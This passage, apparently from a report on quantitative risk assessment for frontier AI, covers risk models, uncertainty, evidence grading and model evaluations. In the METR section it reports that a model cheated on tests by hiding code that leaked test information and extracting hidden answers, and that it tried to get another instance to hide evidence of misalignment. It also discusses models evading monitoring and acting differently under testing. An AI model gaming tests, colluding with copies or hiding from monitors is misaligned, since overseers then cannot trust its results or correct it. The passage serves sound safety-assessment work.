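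A scenario-based model has concrete steps, so a defender can see where to intervene. But it includes only the scenarios that someone chose to model, and workshop participants pointed out that many such estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the risk. This limitation matters more for showing that a system is safe enough than for comparing two safeguards.

Bayesian networks handle dependencies better but require many more probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

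Assuming that a risk model's parameters are independent avoids having to estimate the correlations between them, but Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and hardly anyone has data on all of them. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is poor.

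The two methods are easy to combine. For the coding agent, it would make sense to start with the simple chain and add arrows only where engineers can name a shared cause. One such cause changed the estimate fourfold, but adding forty guessed dependencies would mostly add numbers that nobody had measured.

### A published model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most detailed example of the scenario-based method comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors:

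- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts that each attacker makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage, in US dollars, from a successful attack

They estimated each attack's probability of success by dividing the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplying the probabilities of completing each step given the one before. They began with a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. The figures came from sources such as government agencies, police forces, security companies and case studies, and an outside specialist reviewed each model.

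The team then estimated how AI changes the factors, using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given level.

The research team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a modified *Delphi study*, in which people make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts worked on a scenario about ransomware attacks on small businesses. It has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each person might have to give 50 sets of answers per round. Partly because of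 this burden, the team used human experts for only one scenario. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different security experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

The team combined the experts' answers using *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. It repeats this process many times. The resulting spread of possible damage figures reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

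In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, most of all for amateur phishing. An AI system able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised it further. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from AI drawing in more attackers, while in others AI made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The estimated damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. At least some of the fall is therefore probably a side effect of the method.

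In the small-business scenario, which allows a direct comparison, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The other eight models may therefore understate the increase. The human estimates are not fully reliable either. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline figure.

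The models give attackers unrestricted access to the AI system and leave out new defences, which would tend to overstate the damage. They don't treat rare, extremely costly attacks separately, which could lead to an underestimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The finding that AI helps many kinds of attacker is better supported than the size of any increase, since nobody has yet checked the predictions against later losses.

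### Chance, parameters and the model itself

The coding agent's developer wants to know how wrong the figure of 0.48 events a year might be. The answer depends on what kind of uncertainty the analyst is describing.

*Chance variation*, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty, would remain even if every input were exactly right. At a rate of 0.48 events a year, some years would have none and others would have two. The developer could not predict which years those would be, even with better data.

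*Parameter uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about the inputs. If the attempt rate could lie anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the number of events could lie between 0.048 and 4.8 a year, and the chance of at least one event between 5% and 99%. If the analyst considers attempt rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 equally likely, the overall chance is the average of the three separate chances, or 47%. Averaging the rates first and then applying the Poisson formula would wrongly give 83%.

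*Model uncertainty* concerns the form of the calculation. Suppose events come in groups of four, because a malicious web page usually misleads the agent in four runs before anyone takes the page down. An average of 0.48 events a year then means 0.12 groups a year. The chance of any event in a year is only 11%, but a year with any events would usually have four. The assumption that the two controls fail independently is also part of the model, and dropping it changed the answer fourfold.

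Parameter and model uncertainty are both forms of *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning that more evidence could reduce them. None of the calculations above covers harms the analyst never thought of, so an assessment needs a separate check of its completeness.

### Sensitivity analysis

To find the input that most needs better data, the analyst can run a *sensitivity analysis*, varying one input at a time. In a simple product like the one for the coding agent, doubling any input doubles the result, so what matters is how far each could plausibly be from its assumed value:

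| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 10,000 | 8,000 to 12,000 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Access control fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| Monitoring fails once access control has failed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 to 4 in 5 | 0.24 to 1.92 |
| Out-of-scope attempts per run | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.048 to 4.8 |

The attempt rate is the number to measure next. But changing one input at a time understates the full range. If attempts happen in 1 of 100 runs and monitoring also fails in 80% of the cases that matter, the result is about 19 events a year, four times the highest figure in the table.

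An analyst can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose the developer would delay the wider sale if it expected more than one event a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the attempt rate would only have to rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 480 to pass that threshold. The estimate could easily be wrong by that much, so the decision depends on an attempt rate that the developer doesn't know well enough.

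Sensitivity analysis doesn't show how likely the alternative values are. Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009), stress that it differs from uncertainty analysis. The table shows what an attempt rate of 1 in 100 would lead to, but gives no evidence for or against that rate.

### What clean trials can show

A developer can estimate the rate of out-of-scope attempts by running the agent and counting them. Seeing none in 300 trial runs does not establish that the rate is zero, or even negligible.

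If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, often called the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, the upper limit is about 1%. A higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against it. The trial is very weak evidence against much lower rates, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 300 clean runs about 74% of the time.

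If the agent's attempt rate is 1%, that means 4.8 events a year, so the trial has not ruled out even the top of the original range. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000, which is as many runs as its customers do in three months. The runs also have to be independent and typical of real use. Repeating the same 300 tasks ten times does not produce 3,000 independent runs, and the result means little if the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

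Engineers can measure the controls more easily than the agent's behaviour, because they can stage the attempts themselves. In 1,000 staged attempts under realistic conditions, both controls would fail together about four times if their failures were independent, and about 16 times if the setup fault were as common as supposed. A few days of such testing could settle which case applies, and the risk estimate is four times higher in the second.

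### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Some assessments arrive at extremely small probabilities. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such a figure is only as good as the argument behind it, and applied the point to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million is really giving the risk on the condition that its own analysis is sound. A reader who wants the overall risk has to allow for the other possibility too:

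*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(catastrophe | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(catastrophe | flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose an analysis reports a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the reported figure, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility of error. If the analysts refined their calculation and got one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 100,000.

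The argument's weak point is its figure for the risk if the analysis is flawed, which is usually a guess. A mistake may also have made the estimate too high, or left it almost unchanged. If the risk given a flaw were one in 100,000, the total would be only about 1.1 in a million, close to the report's estimate. The argument therefore shows that nobody can justify a figure of one in a million without also giving reasons to think that errors in the analysis add little to it. It doesn't show that catastrophes are likelier than analysts think.

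A second analysis can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If each analysis then has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, both will be flawed in only 1 of 10,000 cases. The benefit largely disappears if both teams rely on the same untested claim about the monitor. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several models with different assumptions. Where the models disagree, the analyst learns which assumption matters most.

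The correction hardly affects ordinary estimates. A 1% chance of error changes the coding agent's 38% by less than one percentage point, whatever the true risk is if the reasoning is wrong. But if the developer claimed that the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, most of the work of supporting that claim would be checking the reasoning.

### Strength of knowledge

Flage and Aven propose that a risk description should include the knowledge behind a probability, because assumptions can hide much uncertainty. In one of their examples, analysts have to use a crude model of how gas spreads to calculate the chance that a gas leak on an offshore platform ignites, and a reader given only the probability would not know that.

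They grade the uncertainty about each such factor as minor, moderate or significant. It is *minor* only if all four of these conditions hold:

- People understand the phenomena well, and the models are known to predict them accurately enough.
- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- Much reliable data is available.
- Experts broadly agree.

The uncertainty is *significant* if any of the following is true: people understand the phenomena poorly or lack a good model, the assumptions are strong simplifications, data is missing or unreliable, or experts disagree. Anything in between is *moderate*. The analyst then grades sensitivity on the same three levels, by how much the factor would have to change to alter the conclusion. A factor graded significant on both deserves closer study before one that barely affects the result.

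Later researchers often express the grades as strength of knowledge, so that minor uncertainty corresponds to strong knowledge and significant uncertainty to weak knowledge. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the criteria in an appendix, but labels the row for high uncertainty "Strong". The label should almost certainly be "weak", because the row lists poor models, unreliable data and disagreement among experts, and the main text refers to strong, moderate and weak knowledge. Anyone who borrows the scheme should check the original, since an analyst who copied this table would grade the weakest evidence as strong.

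For the coding agent, the number of runs comes from billing records, so its uncertainty is minor. The attempt rate is a guess, and doubling it would change the decision about wider sales, so both its uncertainty and its sensitivity are significant. Significant uncertainty doesn't mean the analyst did poor work. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment of a subject with little data can be better than a less transparent assessment of a subject with plenty.

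The grades leave room for judgment because "much reliable data" has no numerical threshold. Goerlandt and Reniers criticised the scheme as ambiguous in 2016, Flage and Aven replied, and *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (2017) continued the dispute in the journal Safety Science. The scheme also gives the same grade to a factor with excellent data but one disputed assumption and to a factor about which nobody knows anything. Writing a sentence of explanation next to each grade largely solves this problem.

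Flage and Aven also object to describing a probability as uncertain. They argue that a probability already expresses the analyst's uncertainty, given what the analyst knows, and that talk of an unknown "true" probability confuses the people who have to decide. This view works well for a catastrophe that could happen only once, because there are no similar cases from which to measure a frequency. But the coding agent does 120,000 runs a year, so the developer could measure its attempt rate, and a range for that rate is easy to explain.

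### Numbers and words

The Code of Practice does not specify how precise a risk estimate has to be. Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in addition to the modelling required by Measure 3.3. Both must use methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and signatories may express it as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. A risk rating such as "moderate" could therefore meet Measure 3.4, but a capability score alone would not, because it does not estimate the probability or severity of harm.

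Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify which methods count as state of the art, and that experts don't agree either. A signatory therefore has considerable freedom to choose a method that suits it.

There is a serious case for describing risk in words rather than numbers. Numbers look scientific even when they rest on guesses, and a manager may remember "38%" but forget the assumptions and caveats behind it. If an estimate is the product of five guesses and each is off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 32. *Concerns, Challenges, and Directions of Development for the Issue of Representing Uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) questions whether probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare events with catastrophic consequences. It mentions alternatives such as qualitative methods and *interval probabilities*, which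 give a range like 25% to 50% instead of a single figure.

Those who favour numbers reply that words hide disagreement. Two engineers can both call a data leak "unlikely" without noticing that one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000. Murray and colleagues add that it is very hard to refute a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage, whereas people can compare a predicted tenfold increase with later losses. Numbers also let regulators set limits that others can check. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

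The reply is the stronger of the two as long as the analyst publishes the range and the reasons along with the number. Using words instead of a number doesn't remove the uncertainty, and it makes errors harder to find. An imprecise number can also be enough for some decisions. Preventing the agent's setup fault would cut the number of events by about 94% whether attempts happen in 1 of 100 runs or 1 of 10,000, because the attempt rate multiplies the number of events equally with and without the fault. But the same model could not support a promise of fewer than one event a year.

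For the coding agent, the analyst might write: "We expect roughly 0.5 to 2 events a year, depending on whether one fault can disable both controls. If our guess at the attempt rate is ten times too high or too low, the figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 19. We know little about that rate because nobody has measured it in customers' workspaces." A manager who reads this will probably ask for more trial runs before approving the wider sale.

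## Judging how reliable the information is

The estimate of 0.5 to 2 events a year for the coding agent combines billing records, engineers' measurements and a guess. A strength-of-knowledge grade summarizes how well such material supports an estimate, but the analyst has to examine each piece of evidence separately to choose the grade.

It helps to start by writing down the claim, since the same document can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. Suppose the developer's product team reports that the agent made no out-of-scope attempts in 300 trial runs, and the developer wants to claim that such attempts are rare in customers' workspaces (all details about the agent are again invented). The analyst can then ask six questions:

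1. Who produced the evidence, and would a particular answer benefit them? The product team has a launch date to meet.
2. What access did they have? The team could read every command the agent ran. Someone who saw only the finished code would miss any attempt that left no trace in it.
3. What did they measure? The team counted the attempts that access control blocked, so any attempt that got through is missing from the count.
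4. Could someone else repeat the work and get the same result? They would need the tasks, the settings, the exact version of the model and the scoring rules.
5. Does the result apply to real use? The trial tasks were short and tidy, and none of the repositories contained a live password.
6. How old is it? The team ran the trial on the model that the agent used last spring.

For each weakness, the analyst should also note whether it probably makes the result too high or too low. If the direction is unknown, the analyst should widen the estimate's range. In this trial, most of the weaknesses would make the attempt rate look too low, so it would be a mistake to widen the range equally in both directions.

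### Grading schemes from intelligence and medicine

Many intelligence and police services grade each report with a letter and a number, a system often called the Admiralty code. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that cannot be judged. The number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that cannot be judged. An analyst can therefore record that an unreliable source gave a report that others confirm (E1), or that a good source gave a doubtful one (B4). However, the letter depends largely on the source's track record, and the code has no criterion for how measurements were made.

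Medical researchers often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate all the evidence about one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies covered different people or treatments from the ones in question), imprecision, and signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

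GRADE suits AI evidence better because reviewers have to give reasons that others can dispute. But frontier AI has few randomised trials, so most evidence about severe risks would start at low certainty. The Admiralty code's practice of rating the source separately from the information is worth borrowing, because much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from the companies that sell them.

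### A rubric for evidence on loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, which gave 25 assessments. Three of the researchers rated each assessment on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

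- *Construct validity*: whether the study measures the property it claims to measure. A model might recognise a test only because the test was in its training data, for example.
- *Content validity*: whether the study covers all the important aspects of the property.
- *External validity*: whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". One "insufficient" rating made the whole assessment "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" ratings made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on which way the evidence pointed, and anything less made it "weakly" so. The researchers then combined the assessments for each property, and checked how the results would change if the raters had been stricter or more lenient:

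| Property | Assessments for and against | Overall rating | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
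| Persuasion | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 for | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
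| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence. "Weakly plausible" means the evidence points towards the property but has notable flaws. It is not a measure of how probable a disaster is. None of the 25 assessments was rated "reasonable" for external validity.

The rubric is useful mainly because anyone can see why a study got its grade and apply the same rules to a new one. It is less useful for separating strong studies from weak ones, since about 79% of individual ratings were "proceed with caution". All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores. One standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, gave only 0.24. Another, designed for cases where most ratings fall in one category, gave 0.67. The raters had also seen AI-generated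 lists of possible flaws in the studies, so their judgments weren't fully independent. "Speculative" is used both when the studies are poor and when decent studies disagree, as they do on autonomous replication.

The age of the evidence matters most for situational awareness. The rubric covers models released up to mid-2025. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed substantial situational awareness, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not publish a controlled experiment on this, but a direct observation of a recent model should count for more than better-designed studies of older ones when an analyst wants to know whether current models recognise tests.

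Some of the low grades may be permanent. Nobody can responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the open internet, so realistic evidence about replication may never exist. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should expect different evidence for different types of risk. One objection is that easier standards for some risks would make it easier to justify spending on poorly supported fears. It seems better to grade all evidence by the same standard and let the severity of the possible harm determine how much evidence is needed before acting.

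### Model evaluations

Capability tests most often go wrong through weak *elicitation*, which makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, more tools, additional training or more computing time. A model that solves a hacking task in 20% of single attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), and a real attacker can try as often as they like.

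Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and with at least the tools that the model will have in its expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with the elicitation that eight developers reported.

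A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use or hide some of its abilities, and both make the risk look smaller. Faulty test items can push a score either way. If 20 of 100 items wrongly reject correct answers, a model that can solve 90% of the items would score about 72%. If a model has seen the answers in training, or can find them in the test environment, its score will be too high.

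The Code requires evaluations to have three qualities. *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Signatories can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of what the model did. *External validity* means that the results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Code does not separately require that a test measure the property it is named after, although controlling for confounding factors partly covers this.

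Signatories must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their report to the AI Office. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but not to find occasional misconduct. If a model cheated in 5% of runs, five random samples would contain no cheating about 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

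METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

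When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

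| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks that the model completes within the rules |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Performance in the remaining runs |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Tasks that the model passes by any means |

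Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, while over 270 hours would put it far ahead. The interval for the middle figure extends to about five and a half years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

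None of the three methods gives a reliable measure of ability, and METR does not consider any of the resulting figures robust. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Undetected cheating can make it overestimate a model, because those runs count as successes. Counting detected cheating as success gives a model the same credit for copying an answer as for doing the work. Averaging the figures would only hide these problems.

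The test is much better evidence about the model's propensities. It supports the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol often breaks the rules of a task when that helps it pass, at least under METR's conditions. METR cautions that how often this happens can depend on the prompts and the wording of the instructions. If the coding agent has the same tendency, it might alter a customer's tests instead of fixing the code.

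METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but this evidence is weaker than a successful measurement would have been, because the scores came from OpenAI, which made the model, and a trend is least helpful for detecting a sudden departure from it.

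Both news articles report METR's numbers, so an analyst who finds them and METR's post still has only one measurement.

### A trial of novices in the laboratory

In a *human uplift trial*, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Such trials come closer to measuring harm than benchmarks do, but they are expensive, so they may be too small to detect a real effect. They are also slow, so the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear.

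Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 worked with internet access but no AI, while 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

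Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial is weak evidence about whether AI helps. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal, and two more would have given the AI group the higher rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at completion rates this low, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

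The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a *post-hoc* analysis, meaning one they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, although the analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The AI group also got further overall. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

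The trial supports the claim that access to mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete this work in eight weeks. It also makes a very large average benefit unlikely for such people. It does not support the claim that AI gives no help, let alone that it makes novices perform worse.

The results are even weaker evidence about newer models or more skilled users. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended. They were also given their materials and equipment, and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

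Under GRADE, the trial's evidence starts at high certainty. For the claim that mid-2025 models give novices little help, an analyst might reduce that rating to low because the result is so imprecise. For the same claim about models released in 2026, the rating would fall to very low because the evidence is also indirect.

The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models that the participants used and would benefit from a reassuring result. Two funders each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind assessment made it much harder for anyone to steer the result. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study, but they did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group.

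### Incidents, expert opinion and developers' statements

The main error in incident reports is under-reporting, which makes harm look rarer than it is. It can also distort trends. If incidents fell from 100 to 50 while the share reported rose from 10% to 30%, reports would rise from 10 to 15. An incident with good logs can be excellent evidence that something is possible, even when the database it comes from is little help in estimating how often it happens.

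Jackson and colleagues list getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the challenges of risk modelling. The laboratory trial allowed a rare check on such estimates. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both figures were too high, the second by a factor of about five. The forecasters overestimated the benefit of AI, but one trial does not establish that experts always err in that direction. It is sensible to ask experts first about a few quantities that have already been measured, to see how far off their estimates are.

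Developers tend to describe their products as safer than they are, and often as more useful too. A statement that harms the company's interests deserves more trust. For example, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR found this partly reassuring. It reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring detects overt misbehaviour, the monitoring would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR acknowledges that this inference is weaker for a model that is good at hiding such tendencies, and says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less visibly. A fall in incidents could mean that a model is safer or that it has learned to evade monitoring, and METR thinks telling these apart requires deep access to the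 developer's internal systems.

Under Measure 3.1 of the Code, signatories gather several of these kinds of evidence as *model-independent information*, meaning information not specific to one model. The methods include literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and surveys of the public. Signatories use the results to design their model evaluations, but the measure doesn't require them to grade the reliability of what they find. Reliability matters later, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, because they must include a safety margin that allows for problems such as weak elicitation. A signatory that hasn't recorded how good its evidence was will find it hard to justify the size of that margin.

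### Evidence from earlier models

Developers release new models so often that much of the available evidence concerns the previous model. ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to reuse the analysis of a similar medical device if they systematically evaluate the differences between the two devices. The same condition works well for AI models.

METR reasoned in a similar way about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models replicating out of control, which reduced the work needed to assess the new model. METR still checked for changes in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives that were critical to those risks, and found none. It also measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend.

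The Code's comparison with an earlier reference model allows minor increases in benchmark scores that don't materially raise the risk, but it must include a margin for measurement error and missing information. This is stricter than relying on a general impression that two models are alike. However, a model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through a full assessment, whereas ISO 14971's condition at least assumes that the manufacturer has an analysis to reuse.

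Benchmark scores can also miss a change in propensities. Suppose the coding agent's developer replaces the underlying model with one that scores the same but is more inclined to work around a failing test. The old measurements of network settings would still apply, because the settings have not changed. The figures for how often reviewers catch flaws might not apply, if the new model writes longer changes that reviewers are more likely to skim. The old attempt rate would not apply, because it depends on the model's tendencies. It is therefore better to judge each measurement in the earlier assessment separately than to accept or reject the whole assessment.

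### Outside assessors

Under the Code, signatories generally need independent outside evaluators in addition to their own, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody qualified, the signatory has to allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators need enough access to find problems. Under the Code, this access includes, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and the model's *chain of thought*, the text it generates while working towards an answer. The Code also suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire.

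The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

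Without such agreements, a developer would be unlikely to show outsiders an unreleased model or its internal incidents, and an assessor who sees only the public product can miss a lot. But the agreements also leave readers unable to tell whether a missing report means that nobody assessed the model or that the developer blocked the findings. It would help if developers agreed in advance that they may remove confidential details but may not block a conclusion. The Code partly addresses this for evaluators who test a model after release, since a developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

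### Three pieces of evidence about the coding agent

Suppose the analyst has the 300 trial runs, an outside security firm's test of the controls, and a report from one customer. GRADE's four levels work well here as long as each grade applies to a specific claim:

| Evidence | Claim | Grade | Main reasons | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product team saw no out-of-scope attempts in 300 runs | The agent makes such an attempt in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | Very low | Too few runs, an older model, and a count of blocked attempts only | Rate too low |
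| The firm staged 1,000 attempts in copies of five customers' workspaces, and both controls failed in 15 | The controls often fail together | Moderate | The firm can publish freely and others can repeat the test, but the customers volunteered | Failure rate too low, if volunteers are more careful than other customers |
| A customer's logs show the agent opening a live database with a password it found | The agent can do this | High | Complete logs, which the developer's engineers checked | Small |
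| The same report | Such events are rare, because only one customer has reported one | Very low | Most customers don't check their logs | Frequency too low |

The firm's test found 15 joint failures, when independent controls would be expected to produce four. This is strong evidence of a shared cause. With the attempt rate still at 1 in 1,000, the developer should now expect 1.8 events a year (120,000 × 1/1,000 × 15/1,000). That is above the limit of one at which it would delay the wider sale.

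With the current controls, the attempt rate would have to be below 1 in 1,800 to meet that limit. To show this, the developer would need about 5,400 runs with no attempts, by the rule of three. The runs would have to use the current model and realistic workspaces, and the team would have to count both the attempts that access control blocked and those that got through.

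## Checking what the assessment has missed

The estimate of 1.8 events a year for the coding agent counts only the kinds of event the analyst thought to include. It would leave out accidents caused by a customer connecting the agent to something nobody at the developer had imagined. Uncertainty about the risks and scenarios an analysis leaves out is called *completeness uncertainty*. It is harder to deal with than a doubtful attempt rate or a disputed model, because the calculation has no input the analyst could vary to see how much it matters.

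### How nuclear engineers handle omissions

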